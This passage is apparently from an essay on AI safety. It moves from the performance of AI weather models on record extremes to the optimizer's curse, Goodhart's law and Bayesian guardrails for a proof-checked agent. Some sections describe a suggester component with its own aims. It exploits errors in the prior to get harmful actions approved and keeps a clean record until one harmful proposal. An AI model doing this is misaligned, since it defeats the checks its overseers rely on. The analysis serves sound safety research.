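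Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader test, comparing three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the physics-based HRES on record-breaking weather. For every patch of land outside Antarctica and every month of the year, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records, and found 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES did better on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the old record loosely capped their forecasts.

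Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even an ideal forecast can produce this pattern. The AI models in the test give a single value and learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on many summer days the possible temperatures average 38 degrees, so a perfect forecast of the average is 38 every time, and the record is 40. On the days that reach 41 the forecast is 3 degrees too low, and on those that reach 43 it is 5 degrees too low, although the forecaster has made no mistake. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this instance of the forecaster's dilemma and repeated the test on cases in which the forecasts, rather than the outcomes, exceeded the record, and HRES still came first.

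The choice of reference data also affects the result. Thermometers don't cover all land, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues, as is usual, judged HRES and most of the AI models against different reconstructions. Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the models against each of two reconstructions, on a coarser grid. On temperature records, the AI models had smaller errors with one reconstruction and HRES with the other. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with both.

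A fairer test of extrapolation uses models that give a whole range of outcomes with probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI models with the physics-based ensemble from the European centre that runs HRES. They scored every occasion in their 2022 sample, including those without a record. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34 percent better on heat records and 34 to 41 percent better on cold records. For heat far beyond the old record, they scored 55 to 62 percent better. However, only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases alone, one of the AI models scored 18 percent worse than the ensemble.

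Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted the heat records that were hotter than every one of an ensemble's forecasts, which would have taken its users completely by surprise:

| Forecasts | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble after a statistical correction | 9–16% |
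| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 9–17% |

The AI models also gave heat records about the right probability on average, while the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted them too rarely. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the same ensemble predicted heat far beyond the record about eight times too often. They used a different reconstruction of the weather and a more extreme threshold, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, it would be rash to call any of these models calibrated in the tail without specifying the tail and the data.

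### Whether models of mechanisms extrapolate better

The equations of fluid motion don't change when weather exceeds past records, which is the argument for using physics-based models to forecast it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains their results. Later comparisons weaken the general claim, at least for temperature, because AI models that give probabilities did well on record temperatures that weren't in their training data. But those comparisons don't account for the cyclone experiment, in which the same model succeeded or failed depending only on whether its training data included strong storms. AI weather models also depend on physics-based ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that they are trained on reconstructions of past weather made with physics-based models and generally get their starting conditions from those models.

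A model of mechanisms extrapolates well as long as the same mechanisms still determine the outcome. The same equations describe a record heatwave and an ordinary warm day. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also had a detailed physical model, but it left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy. Moving beyond past experience is dangerous mainly when a factor that was unimportant before starts to matter, and neither equations nor data from the old range will necessarily reveal it.

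For the plant, the builders could construct the prior from runs below a certain pressure and check its predictions for the runs above it. They should choose the cut-off before looking at the results, and hold back a range about as wide as the step the agent now wants to take. If the new settings go 20 percent beyond the highest pressure so far, predicting the top 2 percent of the old range is too easy a test. If the prior fails, the builders shouldn't use it to support a proof about the new settings. Passing shows that the prior can predict outcomes across a step of that size within a range where the vessel held, but the engineer still needs a physical reason to believe that the steel behaves the same way over the next 20 percent.

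## How a suggester can steer toward the prior's errors

An engineer who tests the prior on high-pressure runs chooses the test cases, but once the agent is running, the suggester chooses which actions come up for proof. Even when every proof is valid and the verifier works as designed, the prior's errors may be rare among all possible actions and common among the ones the suggester proposes. The suggester might pick the action with the best of many imperfect estimates, search in regions where nobody has tested the model, or use information that the prior lacks.

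### The best of many estimates

Suppose the plant has three possible new settings, all exactly as good as the fallback, and the prior's expected utility for each is off by a random error that averages zero. The setting with the highest expected utility is probably overrated, since a positive error helped put it on top. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

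If the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the best-looking of three equal options falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that covers much larger searches. The expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, is about

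$$(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$$

The last column of the table applies it to the plant, assuming that the prior's errors have a standard deviation of 0.0002.

| Settings searched | Average overestimate of the best-looking one, in standard deviations | Average proved margin if no setting is better than the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.00017 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.00041 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.00065 |
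| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.00097 |

A suggester that searches a thousand settings will almost certainly find one with a proved margin above 0.0005, even though none of them is better than leaving the plant alone.

A required margin makes the search harder but doesn't remove the bias. If no setting is really better than the fallback, every setting that meets the margin is overrated by at least that much. About 1 setting in 160 would meet a margin of 0.0005, and about 1 in 32,000 would meet one of 0.0008. Whether a margin is large enough depends on how many settings the suggester can try.

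These figures assume that the errors are independent. A million slight variations on one setting would share most of their errors, so searching them might do no more harm than searching a few dozen unrelated settings. But an error that all the new settings share can still make them all look better than the fallback, even though it doesn't change which of them looks best.

### Shrinking the estimates

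Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior for the true values. Let *V* be the estimated advantage of a setting, *m* the average true advantage over all settings, τ the standard deviation of the true advantages and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If both follow bell curves, the revised estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

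which pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the errors are large.

Suppose the true advantages average zero, with τ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.0002. The best-looking of a thousand settings will have an estimated advantage of about 0.00072. The formula multiplies this by 0.2 and gives 0.00014, which is the average true advantage of such a setting. The correction works because τ and σ are right. If the builders believe that τ is 0.0002, they will multiply by 0.5 and expect 0.00036, which is 2.5 times the true average.

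The expected utilities in the target theorem are already averages under the agent's prior. If that prior were right given everything it takes into account, the action with the highest expected utility would deliver that utility on average, and nothing would need correcting. The optimizer's curse appears because the prior is wrong, so correcting for the curse takes a second prior over the first one's errors. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of this remedy, ask where the second prior should come from, and one commenter suspects that the method might only mask old mistakes. If the second prior understates the errors in some region, the suggester will find overrated actions there.

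Shrinkage can still be useful when its assumptions are only roughly right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version, evaluated at Meta, reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. An organization that makes many similar choices can use the results to learn how far to shrink its estimates. The agent's builders could do the same for everyday errors by grouping accepted actions by proved margin and checking whether outcomes fall furthest short in the groups with the largest margins. They could not learn much this way about a catastrophe that has never happened.

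### Whether searching still pays

The optimizer's curse makes the winner's estimate too high, but it doesn't follow that picking the winner was a mistake. Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse*, a post about evaluating decision trees. In the example with three equal settings, the suggester loses nothing by choosing the one that looks best. And when the options differ, searching helps. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced:

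| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation. (It is a small example of the flawed calculations that Ord and colleagues warn about.)

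*All I know is Goodhart* makes a similar argument about an agent that maximizes a stand-in for what its designers want. If the errors in the stand-in are as likely to go one way as the other, they cancel out, and the agent's best policy is still to maximize the stand-in.

The argument is sound when the errors are about equally large for every option, but otherwise a search tends to select the options with the largest errors. Suppose the suggester can choose from 900 familiar settings, which are exactly as good as the fallback, and 100 unfamiliar ones, which are worse by 0.0003. The prior's errors have a standard deviation of 0.00005 for the familiar settings and 0.0003 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the best-looking familiar setting will appear better than the fallback by 0.00016, and the best-looking unfamiliar one by 0.00045. A suggester that looks for the largest margin will therefore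 almost always propose an unfamiliar setting, which is 0.0003 worse than the fallback the plant would have used without a search.

The builders could prevent this by shrinking the estimates for unfamiliar settings much more than those for familiar ones, but they would have to know in which settings the prior is unreliable.

### Searching where nobody has tested the model

The overestimate caused by random errors grows slowly as a search widens. In the table for the plant, searching a thousand times as many settings raised the average overestimate from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. A model with systematic errors can fail much more abruptly.

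Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into types. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim for it. The optimizer's curse is close to what they call *regressional* Goodhart, where selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search moves into a region where the measure relates differently to the goal. This may happen because a simple model fitted the old region well enough but not the new one, as when a straight line fits a gentle curve over a short range and misses it badly further out. Or the process itself may change, as when wind gets too strong for the instrument that measures it.

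Suppose each extra 1 percent of pressure at the plant adds 0.00005 to the utility. Under the prior, a burst has a one-in-a-million chance at every pressure, but the true chance doubles with each extra 1 percent.

| Extra pressure | True chance of a burst | Proved margin | True advantage over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 in a million | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 6% | 64 in a million | 0.00030 | 0.00024 |
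| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.00050 | −0.00052 |
| 14% | about 1 in 60 | 0.00070 | −0.016 |

Up to about 6 percent extra pressure, searching for a larger proved margin also makes the plant better off. Beyond that, the true advantage falls while the proved margin keeps rising. At 2 percent, the prior's error is a few bursts in a million runs, so builders who test it only at that pressure will almost certainly miss the error. A weak suggester that tries small changes may never reach the dangerous range, so improving the suggester could make the agent less safe even if the prior and the verifier stay the same.

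Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem "Goodhart's Curse". A powerful search for the option that scores highest on some measure tends to find options whose scores are too high, even if the measure is accurate on average. A stronger search can find smaller flaws in the measure. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with errors in an AI's utility function, but errors in its probabilities can also raise an action's expected utility. He also doubts that the AI could protect itself by taking its own uncertainty into account, because the search would then favour actions that the AI is wrongly sure about.

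Whether the result is worse than doing nothing depends partly on how good things were to begin with. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, *x* and *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and the agent maximizes *x* alone, ending with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. This raises true utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the agent started with 2 of each good, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if the agent started with 3 of each. Neth's subject is a utility function that leaves something out, but a prior that leaves out a hazard can do the same kind of damage, and there is more utility to lose when the fallback is well tuned.

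### What happens when planners search learned models

Robotics researchers can measure this effect directly. They train a *world model*, a program that predicts the result of a sequence of robot actions, and a planner searches for the sequence with the best predicted result. The researchers then run that sequence in a simulator and compare the result with the prediction. The planner corresponds roughly to the suggester and the world model to the prior, although nothing in these systems is proved.

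In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner starts from random actions and adjusts them step by step to reduce the predicted error, a measure of how far the robot will be from its next target. At 720 points in the maze, they carried out the plans it had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. The actual error was 25.3 at the start, 23.0 after ten steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, to about 6.7 by the end, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

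Liu and colleagues explain the result with a short calculation. Let the predicted cost of a plan *a* be its true cost minus the model's optimism, ε(*a*). The direction in which the planner moves is then

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \varepsilon(a)$$

Each step of the search partly improves the plan and partly raises the model's estimate of the plan's value by more than the improvement justifies. Once the easy improvements run out, the search can still raise the estimate without improving the plan.

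At each of 300 points, they also had the model rank eight recorded action sequences from the training data and compared its ranking with the actual results. The correlation was 0.41, and the model picked the best of the eight 27 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance. When the eight plans came from the planner's own search, the correlation was −0.03 and the model picked the best one 12 percent of the time. Someone who tested the model only on recorded actions would have found it moderately useful and would not have learned that it ranked the planner's proposals no better than chance.

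The search still helped. The plan that the model chose from the search results had an average error of 24.3, compared with 30.1 for its choice from the recorded sequences, although the planner's estimate of the improvement was badly wrong.

More search can also help a lot when the model is accurate. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a planner's search four times larger in two simulated environments, using the world models DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. In PushT, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Metaworld, a robot arm does jobs like opening a door.

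| Environment and world model | Tasks | Successes with the normal search | Successes with four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 96 | 62 | 70 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 96 | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 112 | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 112 | 27 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but it solved two fewer tasks with DINO-WM. It solved more with JEPA-WM, though that gain could easily be chance. In one of those tasks, the model predicted that a plan would open a door, but the door stopped halfway. When the planner failed with DINO-WM, the real cost of its lowest-cost plan was typically 2.3 times the predicted cost. The model also predicted higher costs for plans known to work than for the plans the planner chose.

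Jia and colleagues connect these results to the optimizer's curse. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the *N* candidate plans are about equally good, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

When σ is small compared with the real differences between plans, most failures happen because the planner never tried a good plan, and when σ is large, most happen because it picked an overrated one. To check that the cause of failure depends on the model and not just on the task, Jia and colleagues kept the PushT task the same and stored DINO-WM's numbers with less and less precision. Overrated plans caused 22 percent of its failures at full precision, 80 percent at 6 bits and 100 percent at 3 bits.

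Other experiments found that searching harder isn't always dangerous. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search with the same scoring raised success on PushT from 12.5 to 67.4 percent. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners with different search methods on a navigation task. All of them overestimated the reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 units when they planned 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when they planned 30. Adding a gradient-based search to one that samples plans at random did not noticeably increase the overestimate.

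An older paper, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reports that training a language model against a learned measure of quality, on tasks like summarization, improved the true quality at first and then began to reduce it. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the best score would take about 60,000 answers to match the amount of optimization at that turning point. A moderate search may therefore look entirely safe in tests.

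These studies mostly count failed tasks, and a failed attempt to push a block does very little harm. At the plant, correcting the model would take data from burst vessels. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for self-driving cars. Records of competent driving contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them predicts the consequences of mistakes poorly, and a planner that searches for something better than the recorded driving tends to choose manoeuvres that the model overrates. Nobody can collect the missing crash data on public roads, so Qu and colleagues staged crashes in a simulator.

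### A suggester that knows more than the prior

A more accurate prior would reduce all the errors described so far. But a suggester can make the proofs misleading even when the prior is as good as its information allows.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and the prior gives each a 1 percent chance of harm. Exactly 10 of them are harmful, so the prior is perfectly calibrated. Each action adds 0.001 to utility, and harm subtracts 0.05. The expected advantage of each action is therefore 0.001 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the suggester can supply a valid proof for any of them. If it picks at random, 1 percent of its proposals will do harm, matching the prior's estimate. If it can tell which 10 are harmful, it can propose only those, and every proposal will do harm. The agent would then lose 0.049 each time, despite having a valid proof that the action's expected advantage is positive.

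Bayes' rule covers everything between these extremes:

$$\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{suggested})}{P(\text{no harm} \mid \text{suggested})} = \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})} \times \frac{P(\text{suggested} \mid \text{harm})}{P(\text{suggested} \mid \text{no harm})}$$

The odds that a proposed action is harmful are the prior's odds multiplied by how many times more likely the suggester is to propose an action if it is harmful than if it is harmless. If the suggester proposes half of the harmful actions and a twentieth of the harmless ones, this ratio is 10. Prior odds of 1 to 99 then become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. The break-even probability here is 2 percent, so a ratio of just over 2 is enough to make the fallback the better choice.

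In the plant example, the prior gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000, so the ratio has to reach about 500. If one of a million possible settings is catastrophic, a suggester with a ratio of 500 might choose its proposals from that setting and about 2,000 harmless ones. A suggester that searches a million settings in order to propose a few already rejects nearly all of them, so a ratio of 500 doesn't require unusually strong selection. If the proof's utilities cover 100 steps, with the same kind of setting in use at each, the tolerable error falls to a factor of about 10, so the ratio only has to reach about 10.

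Dawid's theorem doesn't rule out steering toward the prior's errors when the suggester uses information the prior lacks, because such a selection isn't admissible. A suggester that picks the option with the largest expected utility under the prior does make an admissible selection, so a prior calibrated on all admissible selections would not suffer from the optimizer's curse.

The builders could in principle update the prior on the fact that the suggester proposed this action, which would make the selection admissible again. But the target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares conditions only on the agent's observation and the action. To condition on the proposal too, the builders would need probabilities for what the suggester proposes when an action is harmful and when it isn't, and the suggester is the component they understand least.

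Extra information can also make the agent safer. If the suggester drops nine out of ten harmful actions and proposes all the harmless ones, the ratio is 0.1, and the chance of harm in the example falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Builders want a capable suggester partly for this reason. The proof is the same whether the ratio is 0.1 or 500.

### Whether the suggester needs bad intent

The ratio in the odds formula is high whenever the things that make the suggester propose an action tend to go together with harm, whatever the suggester's aims.

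Suppose the suggester proposes only settings in the top 0.2 percent for output. If the settings that work the vessel hardest also give the most output, the catastrophic ones may all lie in that top 0.2 percent. In that case the suggester considers all the catastrophic settings but only 1 in 500 of the harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 500. It reaches the break-even point without any information that some settings are dangerous. The planners in the maze and block-pushing experiments were also ordinary optimization routines working as designed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incomplete data, model bias and unsuitable objectives among the causes of unsafe decisions that can occur without an attacker.

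Bad intent makes the problem worse because it can push the ratio much higher and hide the evidence. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of this as *adversarial* Goodhart. In their model, a regulator approves options that score well on a metric

$$M_R = G_R + X$$

where *G*ᵣ is what the regulator cares about and *X* is an error. An agent with a different goal, *G*ₐ, learns what the metric is and then ranks options by *G*ₐ × *X*. It thereby looks for options that serve its own goal and that the metric also overrates. Over all possible options, the agent's ranking may have no correlation with its own goal. Among the options that the regulator approves, it does. The regulator's own selection therefore helps the agent to get what it wants.

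In a system with a suggester and a verifier, *M*ᵣ is the expected utility under the prior and *G*ᵣ is the true expected utility. The verifier approves any action whose *M*ᵣ is provably at least as high as the fallback's. A suggester with its own aims can exploit this by finding actions that serve those aims and that the prior overrates, without forging a proof or breaking into any system.

### How a good record can mislead

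A long run of proposals that worked out well may reassure the engineer. Suppose the suggester has made 10,000 proposals without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance of catastrophe per proposal is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. This is below the break-even probability of 5 in 10,000, so the proofs appear trustworthy.

But suppose 9,990 of those proposals were small adjustments within the plant's usual range, where the prior's one-in-a-million figure is correct. The other 10 used unusual combinations of settings, each with a true chance of catastrophe of 1 in 20. There would still be about a 59 percent chance that none of the 10,000 caused a catastrophe. Each unusual proposal's chance of catastrophe is 100 times the break-even probability, but this is hard to see in the record because nearly all the proposals in it are ordinary.

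The engineer can do better by deciding in advance what counts as unusual and keeping a separate record of unusual proposals. She would then see that she can learn very little about the rate of catastrophe from 10 of them. She would need about 6,000 clean trials, all unusual in the same way, to check the break-even probability.

The separate record helps less if the suggester has aims of its own. A suggester that errs by accident will probably make some of its mistakes on small matters, where the engineer can notice them before they do much harm. A suggester that aims to get a particular harmful action approved has no reason to propose anything harmful before that action, and every good proposal it makes until then improves its record.

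## Requiring the bound to hold under every plausible theory

The target theorem averages over theories of how the plant works, so a suggester can get a dangerous action approved if the theory that predicts the danger has too little weight. The builders could instead require the inequality to hold separately under every plausible theory. The weights would then no longer need to be calibrated, but the set of plausible theories would have to contain the true one.

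Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by imagining a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is safe, the others may outvote the one who is right. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member avoids this, because that estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the builders also need a rule for deciding which ones to include.

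### Making decisions with a set of probabilities

Researchers who study *imprecise probabilities* represent a belief as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Chau (2026) illustrates this in *IPML* with three forecasters. One is certain that it will rain tomorrow, another thinks only that rain is more likely than not, and the third allows any probability from 0 to 1. Using a set makes it possible to express ignorance about the probabilities themselves, which is often called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

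Choosing an action from a set of probabilities requires a decision rule. Suppose the walker thinks only that the chance of rain is between 10 and 30 percent. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility between 0.77 and 0.79, and leaving it at home between 0.70 and 0.90. The *maximin* rule picks the option with the better worst case, which is taking the umbrella. A stricter rule departs from the fallback only if the alternative is at least as good at every probability in the range. If the fallback is to leave the umbrella at home, a walker following this rule leaves it there, because taking it is worse when the chance of rain is 10 percent.

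An agent that must never do worse than its fallback needs the stricter rule. Suppose there are three plausible theories about the plant:

| Theory | New settings | Fallback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new settings have a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | +0.0005 |
| The new settings have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe | 0.9985 | 0.9990 | −0.0005 |
| A flood has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the plant, whatever its settings | 0.9895 | 0.9890 | +0.0005 |

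The worst case for both options is the flood, and the new settings do slightly better in it, so they pass maximin. But the fallback is better if the second theory is true, so the new settings fail the stricter rule, which compares the two options within each theory.

### How far the true theory's weight can fall

Bengio and colleagues consider a system that starts with a list of theories, gives each a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. They use it as a *guardrail*, a program that rejects an agent's proposed action if the chance of harm is too high. The true theory may lose weight through bad luck, for example when an event that is unlikely under that theory happens. The guardrail must not then drop it from the set of plausible theories.

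The proof of a limit on such losses uses the inverse of the true theory's weight, or 1 divided by that weight. Suppose the true theory gives an alarm a 50 percent chance of sounding today, its only rival gives 90 percent, and both start with a weight of 0.5. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's weight falls to 0.357 and the inverse rises from 2 to 2.8. If the alarm stays silent, the weight rises to 0.833 and the inverse falls to 1.2. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average inverse is still 2.

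The same cancellation happens with any number of theories. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale, which means that its expected value never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that gives no expected profit. If the price had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

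$$\text{weight of the true theory} \ge \delta \times \text{its prior weight} \quad \text{at all times}$$

This bound is nearly as tight as possible. Suppose the true theory assigns probability δ to a particular first observation, a rival assigns it probability 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory loses nearly all the weight the bound allows, and no later evidence can restore it.

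### Which theories to include

The guardrail now needs a cut-off, α. It ranks the theories by their current weights, *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ …, and includes the *n*-th theory if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.1, the set contains only the first two theories. The third is excluded because its weight, 0.09, is slightly less than a tenth of 0.99, the sum of the first three weights. If α were 0.05, the set would include the third theory too. Since the sum in brackets is never more than 1, any theory with a weight of at least α is in the set.

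Proposition 4.5 follows almost at once. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm under the true theory}) \le \max_{i \text{ in the set}} P(\text{harm under theory } i)$$

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the true theory has a prior weight of one in a thousand. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The set is always finite, but a cut-off that low can make it very large. If the leading theory has a weight of 10 percent, the set could contain up to about 46,000 theories.

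The argument relies only on the true theory being in the set, so it also applies to expected utility. If the suggester proves the target theorem under every theory in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has proved the theorem under the true theory. The builders don't need accurate weights, but the true theory's prior weight must be above α/δ. They don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess how low to set α.

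The builders also have to choose δ with the stakes in mind. A 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails is 100 times the plant's break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. That 5 percent covers the agent's whole lifetime, and losing the guarantee wouldn't always lead to a catastrophe. But if the builders can't say how often it would, they may want a δ of about 1 in 2,000. In the example, α would then have to be below 1 in 2 million.

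Because the bound holds for every action at once, a suggester can't break it by searching for the action whose average is most overrated. The suggester can still do harm if it has information that the true theory doesn't include, as in the earlier example where it could tell which 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful. Worst-case reasoning therefore doesn't replace limits on what the suggester may choose.

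Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. It implies that the true chance of harm is at most the average chance over all the theories, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With the same figures, an average below 1 in 40 million would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true chance is below 1 in 2,000. Someone who has only an average can therefore get a similar guarantee, but the average must be 20,000 times smaller than the limit it establishes. The weaker bound is often useless. An average of 1 in 1,000, for example, would give an upper limit of 20, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

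If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually gains more weight than any other. It is then enough to check only the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm. But Bengio and colleagues don't say how much data the true theory needs to gain the most weight, and an agent's observations rarely meet the condition because its own actions affect what it sees next.

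### If the true theory has no weight

All these bounds require the true theory to have positive prior weight. If the builders leave it out, no choice of α will put it in the set. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong with a fair coin when the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each toss multiplies the odds between the two theories by 1.5 one way or the other, so the odds drift at random and never settle. After 1,000 tosses, a lead of 32 for heads or tails would be ordinary, and would put the odds at about 430,000 to 1. If heads means harm and the 40 percent theory is ahead, a guardrail with an α of 0.00005 will drop the other theory and give a worst-case probability of harm of 40 percent, below the true 50 percent.

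Similarly, requiring an action at the plant to be safe under 46,000 theories doesn't help if they all omit the flood.

Even if the theories in the set are almost right, that may not be enough, as Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) show in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They first describe a case where small errors hardly matter. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads, while the rest are fair. If someone picks a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, the chance that it is the trick coin is about 91 percent. That figure hardly changes if the person has slightly miscounted the coins or the others are slightly unfair. Inference is robust in this way when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but it can be extremely fragile for quantities that vary continuously.

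In their main example, the aim is to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation near 0.5. Model A contains distributions ranging from concentrated near 0 to concentrated near 1, and gives an estimate of about 0.5. Model B is the same except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where it divides the probability by a billion for every distribution except the few most concentrated near 1. The total variation distance between the models can be as small as we like. But if the observation falls in the gap, only those few distributions make it at all likely, and model B's estimate is close to 1.

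Owhadi and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If the measurements are precise enough, some of the alternative models can give almost any answer, no matter how close they have to be to the original model or how much data there is.

An obvious reply is that someone has to put the gap exactly where the data will fall. Owhadi and colleagues answer that looking for the worst prior after seeing the data is how statisticians normally test sensitivity. Another reply is that such priors are unrealistic because they make the actual data very improbable. To test this, they limit how far the models may differ from a reference distribution in the probability they give the data. The aim is now to estimate the chance that an outcome exceeds 0.75, and the highest estimate before any data is 0.5. If the models may differ from the reference by a factor of *k* in either direction, the highest estimate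 after the data is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/k^2}$$

This is 0.5 for *k* = 1, 0.8 for *k* = 2 and 0.99 for *k* = 10. At *k* = 1 the answer is perfectly stable, but only because every model gives the data the same probability, so nobody can learn anything from the data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that a greater ability to learn means less robustness.

The first reply still has some force for builders who fix their prior before the data arrive. If model A is right, an observation will rarely fall in a gap whose position was set in advance. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise found that large increases in total variation distance after updating must be rare. Owhadi and colleagues themselves accept that worst-case ranges are not the only measure of robustness.

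Because of this result, the guardrail's builders can't simply add every model within a small distance of their own to make sure they include the true one. After precise measurements, for almost any action, that set would contain a model under which the action fails the bound. The builders have to choose particular theories that they consider possible, so they may still leave out the true one.

### The exploding bandit

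Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a gambling game in which an agent plays a slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten known features, each either present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, but the agent isn't told which ones count. There are 1,024 possible sets of features that count, all equally likely at the start, and every reward gives some evidence about which set is correct. The agent picks partly at random but is more likely to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

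If a single reward exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The best arms are therefore also the most dangerous. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a chosen limit, and the game also ends if it forbids them all. The researchers ran 10,000 games with various limits and compared four guardrails:

- The "cheating" guardrail knows the true theory. It almost eliminated deaths when the limit was low enough, but deaths were common when the limit was 10 percent. Even a constant 10 percent risk would kill the agent in 93 percent of 25-step games.
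- The averaging guardrail uses the average chance of an explosion over all the theories. It had no deaths at low limits but many at higher ones, and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk raised the reward up to a point, but at the 10 percent limit, early deaths began to reduce it. For middling values of α, it performed much like averaging.
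- The guardrail for independent observations was about as cautious as the previous one with a low α, although the game breaks its assumptions.

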